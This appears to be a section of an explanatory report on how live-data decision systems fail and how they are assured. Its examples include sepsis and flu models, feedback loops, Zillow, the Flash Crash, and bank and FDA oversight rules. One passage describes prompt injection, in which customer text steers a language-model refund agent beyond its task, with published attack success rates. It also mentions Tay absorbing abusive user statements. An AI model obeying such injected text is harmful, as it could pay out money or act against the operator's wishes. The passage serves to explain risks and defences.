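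That diagnosis rests on the clinicians' judgement. The alert count does not settle it, because the researchers did not measure accuracy, and many of the alerts may have been for COVID-19 patients sick enough to warrant them. Either way, a nurse has only a fixed amount of time to respond to alerts. The shutdown seems to have been temporary, since Michigan was using the original model's alerts again before it adopted a new version in late 2024.

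#### Poor accuracy before the pandemic

The best-known measurement of the sepsis model's low accuracy predates COVID-19, although people sometimes cite that low accuracy as evidence of drift. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only about 12% involved sepsis.

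The study also reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model's AUC in the study was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The two figures measure different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the validation, explains that Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well on such a test by responding to signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The validation excluded scores that came after the clinician had acted. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*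 (2024), a later analysis used only data recorded before any sepsis test or treatment and found that the model did no better than chance.

The problem had therefore been in the definition of the outcome from the first day. Monitoring for drift would have missed it, because a consistently poor model does not trigger an alarm designed to detect change.

#### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fit to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

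The score needed to catch that 60% was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a threshold tested in one place can be badly wrong elsewhere, even after local fitting. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Google Flu Trends

The Epic studies cannot fully separate the effects of drift from the model's original weakness. Google Flu Trends is a clearer case because it first passed a reasonable test, and its estimates were later too low at one time and too high at another.

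Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes this figure from clinics' reports one to two weeks late, and Google hoped to be faster. Its engineers took weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches, chose the 45 that best tracked the CDC's figures between 2003 and 2007, and fitted a linear model to them. They then tested the model on the 2007–08 season. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* reports an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures across nine regions.

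In the spring of 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1, began to spread outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with official records for ten flu seasons. At the national peak of that first wave, 2.7% of visits were for flu-like illness, and Google's estimate was 1.5%. In New York City, the flu-like share of emergency visits reached 14.3%, but the estimate for New York peaked at 1.4%.

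Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) investigated the failure for Google and the CDC in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. Searches for flu complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, had made up 48% of the model's query volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the amount of illness predicted, but searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the official figures. Most of the model's inputs had changed meaning, and nothing in the 2003–2007 data could have shown which ones would.

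Google updated the model in September 2009, using data from the spring wave and about 160 search terms. The new model fitted that wave closely, with a correlation of 0.945, but it had been trained on it. The autumn was a fairer test, and the model tracked the national figures well. But in the 2012–13 season, it estimated a peak of 10.6% when the official figure was 6.1%. Over the whole season, its estimate of illness above the normal background was 2.7 times too high.

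The system still scored well in 2012–13 on the measure Google had used to validate it. Olson and colleagues calculated an R², the share of the week-to-week variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, of 0.90. But correlation and R² ignore scale, so estimates that are exactly double the true figure every week still have a perfect correlation of 1. A health department deciding how many beds to prepare needs to know the size of the epidemic, which these measures leave out.

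Correlation can also be unstable. Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.29 for the original model during the first wave, while Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.91, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.95. Cook and colleagues excluded two weeks when news coverage was intense, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Both groups found that the estimates were too low.

Olson and colleagues suspect that news coverage led healthy people to search about flu in 2012–13, but they could not check this because Google kept the search terms secret. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) argue that the large errors were mostly avoidable, since the official figures arrived within two weeks. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, Google recalibrated the model for the following season. Getting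 outcomes quickly helps only if someone compares them with the estimates and has the authority to act.

### Inputs that an adversary can write

An adversary chooses inputs for their effect on the model's decisions, whereas drift usually has causes unrelated to the model. Live sources make this manipulation possible because people outside the organisation add data to them, and anyone who controls part of the model's input has some influence over its output.

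In card fraud, the thief chooses the amount, shop and time of a payment but has less control over the cardholder's past payments, which the bank stores itself. The bank can therefore trust some features more than others, and listing who can alter each one is a useful first step in any assessment.

An average error rate from a held-out test gives little protection against someone who is looking for the errors. Suppose the bank's 2,000 daily frauds are of two types. The model blocks 96% of the 1,500 common ones and 32% of the 500 rarer ones, which gives 1,600 blocks and a recall of 80%. If thieves notice which type succeeds more often and all switch to it, the model blocks 640 frauds and recall falls to 32%. The model still detects each type as well as it did in the test, and recall falls only because the thieves have changed the mix.

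Retraining lets the bank respond to new tactics, but it also lets adversaries influence what the model learns. *AI Fails* (Rotner, Hodge and Danley, 2020) describes Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from its conversations with young adults. Within hours it was repeating some users' racist and sexist statements. Freezing the parameters prevents this kind of manipulation, though adversaries can still choose the inputs.

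An agent built on a language model may also follow text in a web page or message that reads like an instruction, a weakness security researchers call prompt injection. The model receives its operator's instructions and the text it looks up as one sequence of words, and has no fully reliable way to identify which words it should treat as instructions. The refund agent described earlier has to read customers' messages, so any customer can attempt a prompt injection without statistical knowledge or access to the shop's computers.

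How often these attacks succeed depends on the model and the safeguards around it. In August 2025, the AI developer Anthropic began a pilot of an agent that operates a web browser and published results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. These are the developer's own figures for an early product, and later models may resist better. Results from a fixed set of attacks are also a poor guide to how often an adversary would succeed by adjusting the text until something works.

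The harm also depends on the agent's permissions. If the refund agent can only draft a reply for an employee, a successful injection produces a bad draft. If the agent can pay refunds itself, the money may be gone before anyone reads the message.

### Visible signs and test results

The table compares what people could have noticed in operation with what a test before deployment would have shown.

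| Mechanism | Visible sign | What a pre-deployment test would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline fault (Cloudflare) | Error pages from the new proxy; from the old one, a score of zero for every request | Normal results on held-out requests; a crash if testers had supplied an oversized file |
| Dependence on one sensor (737 MAX) | Repeated nose-down movements and two sensors that disagreed | Correct behaviour with working sensors; dangerous behaviour with a lasting false reading |
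| Base-rate drift (invented fraud system) | 7% fewer blocks, with about half the former share of frauds among them | Correct recall and false-alarm rate; a precision valid only at a 0.2% fraud rate |
| Pandemic drift (Epic sepsis model) | 43% more alerts from 35% fewer patients | Poor accuracy, if testers had excluded scores from after clinicians acted; nothing about COVID-19 |
| Changed search behaviour (Google Flu Trends) | A growing gap from official figures published one to two weeks later | A correlation of 0.97 |
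| Manipulated inputs | Often nothing until outcomes arrive, or an agent acting outside its task | The average error on cases that nobody had designed to deceive the model |

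## How decisions change the data and failures spread between systems

Most of the changes described so far had causes outside the system, such as a virus, a thief or a faulty database query. A model's own decisions can also change the data it later receives or learns from, in a cycle called a feedback loop. The decisions affect which outcomes anyone sees, how people behave, and who chooses to deal with the organisation. Feedback loops can also run through several organisations, because one firm's decisions are often another firm's inputs.

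### Outcomes that never arrive

When the invented bank blocks a payment, no money leaves the account, so the cardholder has nothing to dispute and the bank doesn't get the usual outcome. An investigator can often find out whether the payment was honest by phoning the cardholder. If the bank has no staff for this and learns only from disputes, it has outcomes only for the 988,420 payments a day that it let through, of which 400 were frauds. The fraud rate in its records is then 0.04%, a fifth of the true rate.

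The error is much larger for some payments than for others. The table splits the same day's payments into "rapid" ones, from cards used several times in the past hour, and the rest.

| Per day | Rapid payments | Other payments |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Frauds | 1,500 | 500 |
| True fraud rate | 7.5% | 0.051% |
| Payments let through | 10,020 | 978,400 |
| Frauds let through | 20 | 380 |
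| Fraud rate in the bank's records | 0.20% | 0.039% |

Rapid payments are about 147 times as likely to be fraudulent as other payments, but in the records they appear only about five times as likely. If the bank fits a new model to these records, the model may stop blocking most rapid payments. Up to 1,480 more frauds a day would then go through, or 66,600 over the 45 days before the first disputes arrived. A model fitted to those disputes would block rapid payments again, and the cycle could restart.

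Selective outcomes also make the bank's tests unreliable. Its records include only the frauds that the current model missed, so the bank cannot calculate the model's recall from them. If it tests another model on the same records, the test counts how many of the 400 missed frauds the new model catches, but not how many it would miss of the 1,600 that the current model caught.

The problem of selective labels arises when a decision determines which outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical statisticians had described a closely related one, verification bias, by 1983. Verification bias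 arises when doctors give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect of having the disease. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found selective labels in child welfare, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard statistical corrections for missing cases often fail, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. One common correction gives extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. But if a bank always blocks a certain kind of payment, it has no observed cases of that kind to weight.

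*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreements between people as a source of the missing information. If two judges see similar cases and one releases defendants whom the other would detain, the behaviour of those released is evidence about those detained. But the paper describes the assumptions needed to calculate a model's exact error rate as "overly strong".

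A bank with one automated rule has no such disagreements, but it can create some by letting through a random 1% of the payments it would otherwise block. That is about 116 payments a day, 16 of them frauds. At the costs assumed earlier, the bank loses $1,600 to fraud and saves about $1,000 by wrongly blocking fewer payments, so the information costs it about $600 a day. The bank then counts each released payment as 100 in its records. Random release is cheap for card payments, but few people would accept a court that released dangerous defendants at random to improve its data.

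### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. It gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges them likely to default. The high rate then makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using the model with those parameters. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how bad the model's prediction is for a case z, for example by its squared error. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

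PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary training holds the distribution fixed and adjusts only the predictions. Here θ appears twice, because changing the model changes the data as well.

A model can therefore be best in two senses. A stable model has the lowest possible loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models, with each model judged on the data it would produce.

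Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. For example, on tosses where the coin favours heads, the forecast might be 0.5 + θ and the true chance of heads 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable value of θ is 0.25, because a forecast of 75% makes the chance exactly 75%. The optimal value, one third, gives a forecast of 83.3% and a true chance of 76.7%, so the forecast is too high by almost seven percentage points. Yet the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. Low performative risk therefore does not guarantee good decisions, since a lender could reduce its prediction error in the same way, by setting terms that make risky borrowers almost certain to default.

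#### When retraining settles down

Suppose a model predicts a single number, θ, and using it makes the average outcome 10 + eθ, where e is the strength of the feedback. A shop might predict sales of a product, for example, and give it more shelf space when the prediction is high. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, so each retraining follows one line:

new θ = 10 + e × old θ

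| Retraining | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Long run | Tends to 20 | Grows without limit |

With e = 0.5, the distance to 20 halves at each step. With e = 1.2, each retraining responds to a change that the previous one caused and causes a larger one. A stable value still exists, at −50, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts there exactly. (If the spread of outcomes stays constant, the stable and optimal values are the same in this example, which is why the coin is needed to tell them apart.)

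Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit change in the parameters, where the shift is the least average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. The minimum curvature of the loss, γ, measures how firmly the data determine the best parameters. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. For squared error in the shop example, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes e < 1, which agrees with the table.

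When the condition does not hold, retraining can fail to converge. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Each retraining then switches the model's prediction between 1 and 0, without end, much as the invented bank could alternate between blocking rapid payments and allowing them.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved. This is reassuring for an organisation that simply retrains on recent data, provided it knows that its feedback is weak. They tested the theory on real credit records but simulated how applicants would respond, so they chose the strength of the feedback, ε, rather than measuring it at a working lender.

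The theory also assumes that using the same model always produces the same data, which excludes changes caused by outside events such as recessions and new viruses. In practice, outside events and the model's own decisions change the data at the same time. A shop that sees average sales rise from 10 to 15 cannot tell from that alone whether its customers changed or its own shelving did. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) therefore treats detecting drift caused by predictions as a separate problem. The theory also requires curvature that a neural network's loss usually lacks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) supplies a version for these networks in which the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

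The problem is worse when an organisation sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a range of models would accept the same applicants, all of whom succeed. The organisation's records show only successes whichever of these models it uses, and contain nothing about the people it refused. A later section covers simulations of hospitals that retrain on records their own models have altered.

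### Zillow and adverse selection

Sometimes the people affected by a model's decisions choose which cases it gets. Suppose a company's model values every house on a street at $400,000. Half are worth $420,000 and half $380,000, because of views, damp and other things the model has no data on. The company offers $390,000 for each. Owners of the worse houses accept, but owners of the better ones refuse unless they are in a hurry to sell. The company loses $10,000 on each of the worse houses. This is called adverse selection, and a test on all the houses would miss it because the model's errors average zero across the street.

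Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a programme called Zillow Offers. It made quick cash offers, did light repairs and resold them. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the programme depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). Zillow also had to wait roughly that long to learn whether an offer had been too high. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so it was buying homes much faster than it was learning whether it had overpaid.

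#### What Zillow reported

On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying programme, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It predicted a further $240 million to $265 million of losses. The widely quoted total of $569 million is the first write-down plus the top of that forecast. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives a write-down of $407.9 million for the whole year and a pre-tax loss of $881.5 million for the part of the business that included Zillow Offers.

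In its annual report, Zillow Group blames unpredictable prices, limited capacity and other operational problems, all made worse by the pandemic and an unusual housing market. On the November call, it told investors that its forecasts had been both too high and too low. It had aimed to keep its margin on each home within two percentage points of breaking even, but the margin went from 5.8% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth.

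These statements show that Zillow overpaid and that its forecasts were much less reliable than it had planned for, but they do not establish adverse selection. Adverse selection alone would push a buyer towards overpaying, so errors in both directions suggest at least some ordinary forecasting failure.

#### Later explanations

The best evidence for adverse selection predates Zillow's losses. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied sales between 2013 and 2018 in five American housing markets. Companies that bought houses by algorithm avoided the quarter of homes that were hardest to price from recorded features, and earned their lowest returns on homes that were difficult to price. One would expect this if sellers knew things that were missing from the algorithms' data.

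Their economic model also predicts that when owners can sell within about 30 days by the usual route, a quick offer at a discount will attract few owners of good houses. In a simulation of such a fast market, around 80% of the homes the company bought after a favourable signal were low quality. The American market was similarly fast in the summer of 2021. In June, homes typically found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues conclude that companies should have bought fewer homes, but decline to speculate about why Zillow bought more.

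One of them, Amit Seru, went further in an interview with Kiger (2021) for *Flip Flop*, saying that Zillow had moved into unusual houses and had bid above its own model's values for ordinary ones. Investors suing the company make a similar claim. Their lawyers say in KTMC's *Zillow Group, Inc* that managers added large "overlays" to the algorithm's prices in spring 2021 to buy more homes. In the headings of the amended complaint, also published by KTMC, the investors allege that managers thought the model was pricing homes too low. Zillow contests the case, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027.

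If the investors are right, the losses came partly from people overriding the model, so they are weaker evidence about the model itself. Adverse selection is still a plausible contributor, because higher offers make it more profitable to sell a house with hidden faults. But nobody has published a breakdown of the losses into market movement, adverse selection and deliberate overpayment.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

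Zillow's pricing system dealt with human sellers, but in financial markets many buyers and sellers are automated and respond within milliseconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down for the day, fell about another 5% within minutes and then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the main reconstruction of the crash. Staff of two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the report, but the commissions expressed no view on its findings. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

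Investors were nervous about Greece's debts, and many had withdrawn from the market. By early afternoon, standing orders to buy E-Minis had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual-fund company, named by Mother Jones (2010) as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm had one live input, the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. Its target was to sell 9% of that number, regardless of price or how little time had passed.

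The rule is sensible if heavy trading means many buyers, but that afternoon heavy trading did not mean that. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in that period, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Trading volume rose without many new buyers, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company, using methods that also considered price and time, had taken more than five hours.

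A simplified calculation shows how the rule could feed itself. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract that the algorithm sells leads to c trades in total as it passes from firm to firm. Then

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + c × this minute's sales)

This is the shop's retraining equation with different numbers, and the feedback strength is now 0.09c. If each contract changes hands five times, sales settle at about 1,640 a minute. If it changes hands twelve times, the strength is 1.08, and sales keep growing until the order runs out. Sales settle only if each contract changes hands fewer than about eleven times. These figures are invented, and the real market was less regular, but they show why the same rule can be harmless one day and dangerous another.

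The fall spread to ordinary shares through traders who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many automated trading firms then stopped trading because of the sharp price moves. With few real offers left, some orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and shares traded at a penny or less, or at as much as $100,000, according to TraderPlanet. By then, a five-second automatic halt in futures trading had interrupted the fall in the E-Mini (such halts are discussed in the case for limiting what systems may decide).

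This could happen without any component breaking. A test of the selling algorithm on a normal day's records would have shown it keeping to its 9% target, but would have missed the feedback because recorded trades cannot respond to new sales.

#### Disagreement about the causes

Economists dispute how much the large sale mattered. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found from transaction records that the most active high-frequency traders traded much as they had on the previous three days. A change in their behaviour is therefore unlikely to have set off the crash, though their usual trading did not stop it. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, put more weight on the hours beforehand, when one-sided trading, by their measure, was already rising and driving away firms that would normally buy. Andersen and Bondarenko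 (2014) replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that the measure peaked after the crash, so it would have been a poor warning. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, emphasise a breakdown in trading between the futures and share markets.

American prosecutors later identified another possible cause of the crash. In 2016 Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Such orders give other traders' programs a false picture of supply and demand.

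Several of these explanations can be true together, since a large sale does the most damage when buyers have already left. The documents establish what rule the selling algorithm followed, but any estimate of how far prices would have fallen under a different rule depends on assumptions about how the other traders would have reacted.

### Failures with a common cause

In the Flash Crash, systems with different rules reacted to one another. Systems can also fail together without interacting if they depend on the same thing, which engineers call common-cause failure. In the Cloudflare outage, for example, one faulty file affected thousands of unrelated websites at once.

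Suppose ten banks each use a fraud system that fails on 1% of days. The table compares three cases. In the middle one, a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared supplier whose faults affect all ten banks.

| Chance on a given day | Independent failures | One failure in ten shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular bank's system fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| At least one system fails | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
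| All ten fail | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

Each bank's failure rate is the same in every column, so no bank can discover the difference by testing its own system. Sharing makes days with any failure rarer, but it makes all ten systems failing at once far more likely, and even a small shared part accounts for nearly all of that risk. If one bank's system wrongly blocks payments, its customers can use another bank's card, but if all ten do so, shops lose sales and people may be unable to buy food or fuel.

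Different banks can share a cause of failure. They may buy the same data, such as a list of stolen cards, so that an error in it reaches every model. They may rent computing from one company, or use the same model. Even separately built models can make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar records, because a new kind of fraud will be missing from all those records. Counting suppliers can therefore overstate how independent the banks are. Ten banks with ten vendors still depend on one firm if all the vendors buy their data from it.

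But sharing a supplier may lower every bank's own failure rate, because a large supplier can afford better security and testing than a small bank. A regulator has to weigh fewer failures overall against a greater chance that they happen together. A bank that looks only at its own record has little reason to consider the chance of simultaneous failures.

### What financial-stability bodies have found

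In 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the global financial system, warned that AI could increase dependence on outside suppliers and make markets move together more, according to Finadium's *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*.

A year later, the FSB's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) reported that global technology companies were gaining control of more parts of the AI supply chain, though competition in hardware had also grown. Its case study covers financial firms' reliance on a few critical suppliers. The FSB (2025) press notice raises concerns about how essential a supplier's service is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a firm could switch to another supplier.

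The FSB moved on to advice in June 2026, when it consulted on 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) describes them as covering governance across the firm and the management of risks during development and use, among other matters. The FSB has since finalised them. At a meeting in June, reported by the FSB (2026), members worried more generally that a combination of shocks could set off several weaknesses in the financial system at once. The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, then named the most advanced AI models as a risk alongside growing debt in financial markets, in a letter to G20 finance ministers on 31 August that is summarised in Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026).

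The warnings are reasonable, but the evidence behind them is mostly indirect. The 2025 report drew on a survey of financial authorities, many of which had only begun to monitor these risks and had trouble collecting data, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025). Some of the indicators the report proposes are proxies. A supplier's market share, for example, measures how many firms would be affected if its service stopped, but not how often those firms' models make the same wrong decision while it is working.

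Regulators could measure that more directly by sending the same invented payments or loan applications to many banks' models and counting how often several err on the same case. If two models each got 1% of cases wrong independently, both would be wrong on about 1 case in 10,000. If both were instead wrong on 1 case in 200, each would share half of its errors with the other, even if they came from different suppliers.

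## The case for approving a fixed version and reviewing each change

There are four main views on how to assure a live-data decision system. One is that someone independent should approve a fixed version and review every later change before it goes into use. Another is that operators should monitor inputs, decisions and outcomes statistically, and step in when these move too far. A third is to keep updating the model and its assurance case together. The last is to limit what the system may decide, so that its mistakes do less harm. Organisations often combine these approaches, and the dispute is mostly about which should be the main one.

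### Evidence about one version

The first reason to approve a fixed version is that a test measures the errors of one particular model. If the invented bank tests version 7 of its fraud model and then runs version 8, it has not measured the errors of the model that is now blocking payments.

The old evidence still has some value if the two versions mostly agree. If the bank runs both on the same payments and they decide differently on a share d of them, their overall error rates can differ by at most d, because they make the same mistakes on the rest. If d is 0.1%, they disagree on 1,000 payments a day. The share of honest payments blocked can then rise from 1% to about 1.1% at most, so the bank's claim that it blocks at most 1.5% still holds without a new test.

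The claim about frauds cannot be carried over to version 8, because all 1,000 payments could be frauds that version 7 blocks and version 8 lets through. Recall would then fall from 80% to 30%. This method could support the claim of at least 75% recall only if the versions disagreed on no more than 100 payments in a million. That is hard to achieve with a retrained model, so when the outcome is rare, even a small change usually needs its own test.

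A fixed version also lets people reconstruct a decision. Suppose a customer complains in June that the bank blocked a legitimate payment in March. If the bank has kept the inputs and the model version, it can rerun the model on the payment, get the same score, and change one feature at a time to find which ones affected it. An online learner that updated after every outcome would have produced about 90 million versions since March. The bank could recover the one that blocked the payment only if it had stored that version's parameters or could replay every update in order.

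Approving a fixed version also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. A named person can approve a version after reading its test results. If the model updates itself without review, nobody has assessed the version that made the decision.

This approach works only if the "version" includes more than the model's parameters. Cloudflare's model had not changed when its feature file brought down websites. The fraud system's version therefore also includes the pipeline, the feature definitions and the threshold. The refund agent's version would include the instructions, the tools and the policy page, and the shop would have to review each edit to that page.

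### Banks

For fifteen years, American bank supervisors asked for roughly this approach, mainly through the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies counted a model's inputs and reports as part of the model, and wanted banks to validate these as well as the calculation.

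A bank generally validates a model before first using it. People who did not build the model and have no stake in it should do most of this work. They examine the design and the data behind it, and test how the model behaves with extreme inputs. If they find serious faults, the bank should reject the model or use it only under tight constraints until the faults are fixed. Once the model is running, only approved people may alter its code, and the bank logs every change. It validates material changes and reviews each model at least once a year.

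The agencies asked banks to keep monitoring models after approval and to track how often staff override them, since frequent overrides suggest that a model needs revision. They also asked for back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that developers did not use to build the model, and warned that testing on a held-out sample cannot replace it.

The Federal Reserve and OCC described a side-by-side test for an adjusted model. The invented bank would score the same payments with both versions, wait 45 days for the outcomes, and compare the results. If the adjusted version does no better, the agencies say it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. The number of reviews depends on what counts as a material change, so a bank that classed every monthly refit as immaterial could avoid most of them.

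#### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text known as SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The table draws on both texts and on a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

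| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to banks with assets of | $1 billion or more | Over $30 billion |
| Use before validation | Only if validation is not feasible, with compensating controls | Also for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Old and new versions side by side | Described as an important test | Not mentioned |
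| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies also say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow SR 26-2, though they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. SR 11-7 was formally guidance too, but banks treated it as more than advice. Orrick reports that SR 11-7 led banks to spend heavily on fixed validation cycles and documentation, and that the industry thought examiners applied it more rigidly than intended.

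The new guidance still covers the hypothetical fraud model, because the Federal Reserve applies its principles to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. It would not cover a bank's refund agent, because the agencies consider such systems too new and fast-changing, and leave the choice of controls to each bank. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, agrees that the old rules fitted language models badly but objects to removing them without a replacement. It also predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test their agents.

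That criticism seems fair. An agent is harder to hold to a fixed version than a classifier, because its behaviour can change when someone edits a web page. Banks also have less guidance on how to do it. The agencies acknowledged this gap in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

### Medical devices

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device in the United States usually has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer that often refits its software would have to apply repeatedly. In 2019 the FDA proposed reviewing planned changes in advance, and in December 2022 Congress gave it explicit legal authority to do so. The manufacturer describes these changes in a change-control plan, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan.

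The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, and the performance expected after each.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results that a new version must achieve.
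- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device will generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. The FDA kept the same three parts when it reissued the guidance as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in August 2025.

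A plan can also cover software that updates itself automatically. The reviewer then approves a rule for producing versions and never sees most of the versions. This is a weaker form of the fixed-version view, because the reviewer has read about the test used for each new version, but only the manufacturer has seen the result. The quality of the test therefore matters a great deal. The FDA wants test data that are independent of the training data, generally from several sites that contributed nothing to training. The second Epic sepsis model shows why, since different health systems needed very different thresholds.

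The law also guards against gradual decline. Manufacturers often get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change-control plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. Without a fixed point of comparison, small losses can add up. Suppose the bank accepted any monthly refit whose recall was no more than one percentage point below the previous version's. Recall could fall from 80% to 68% in a year without breaking the rule.

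### Aviation

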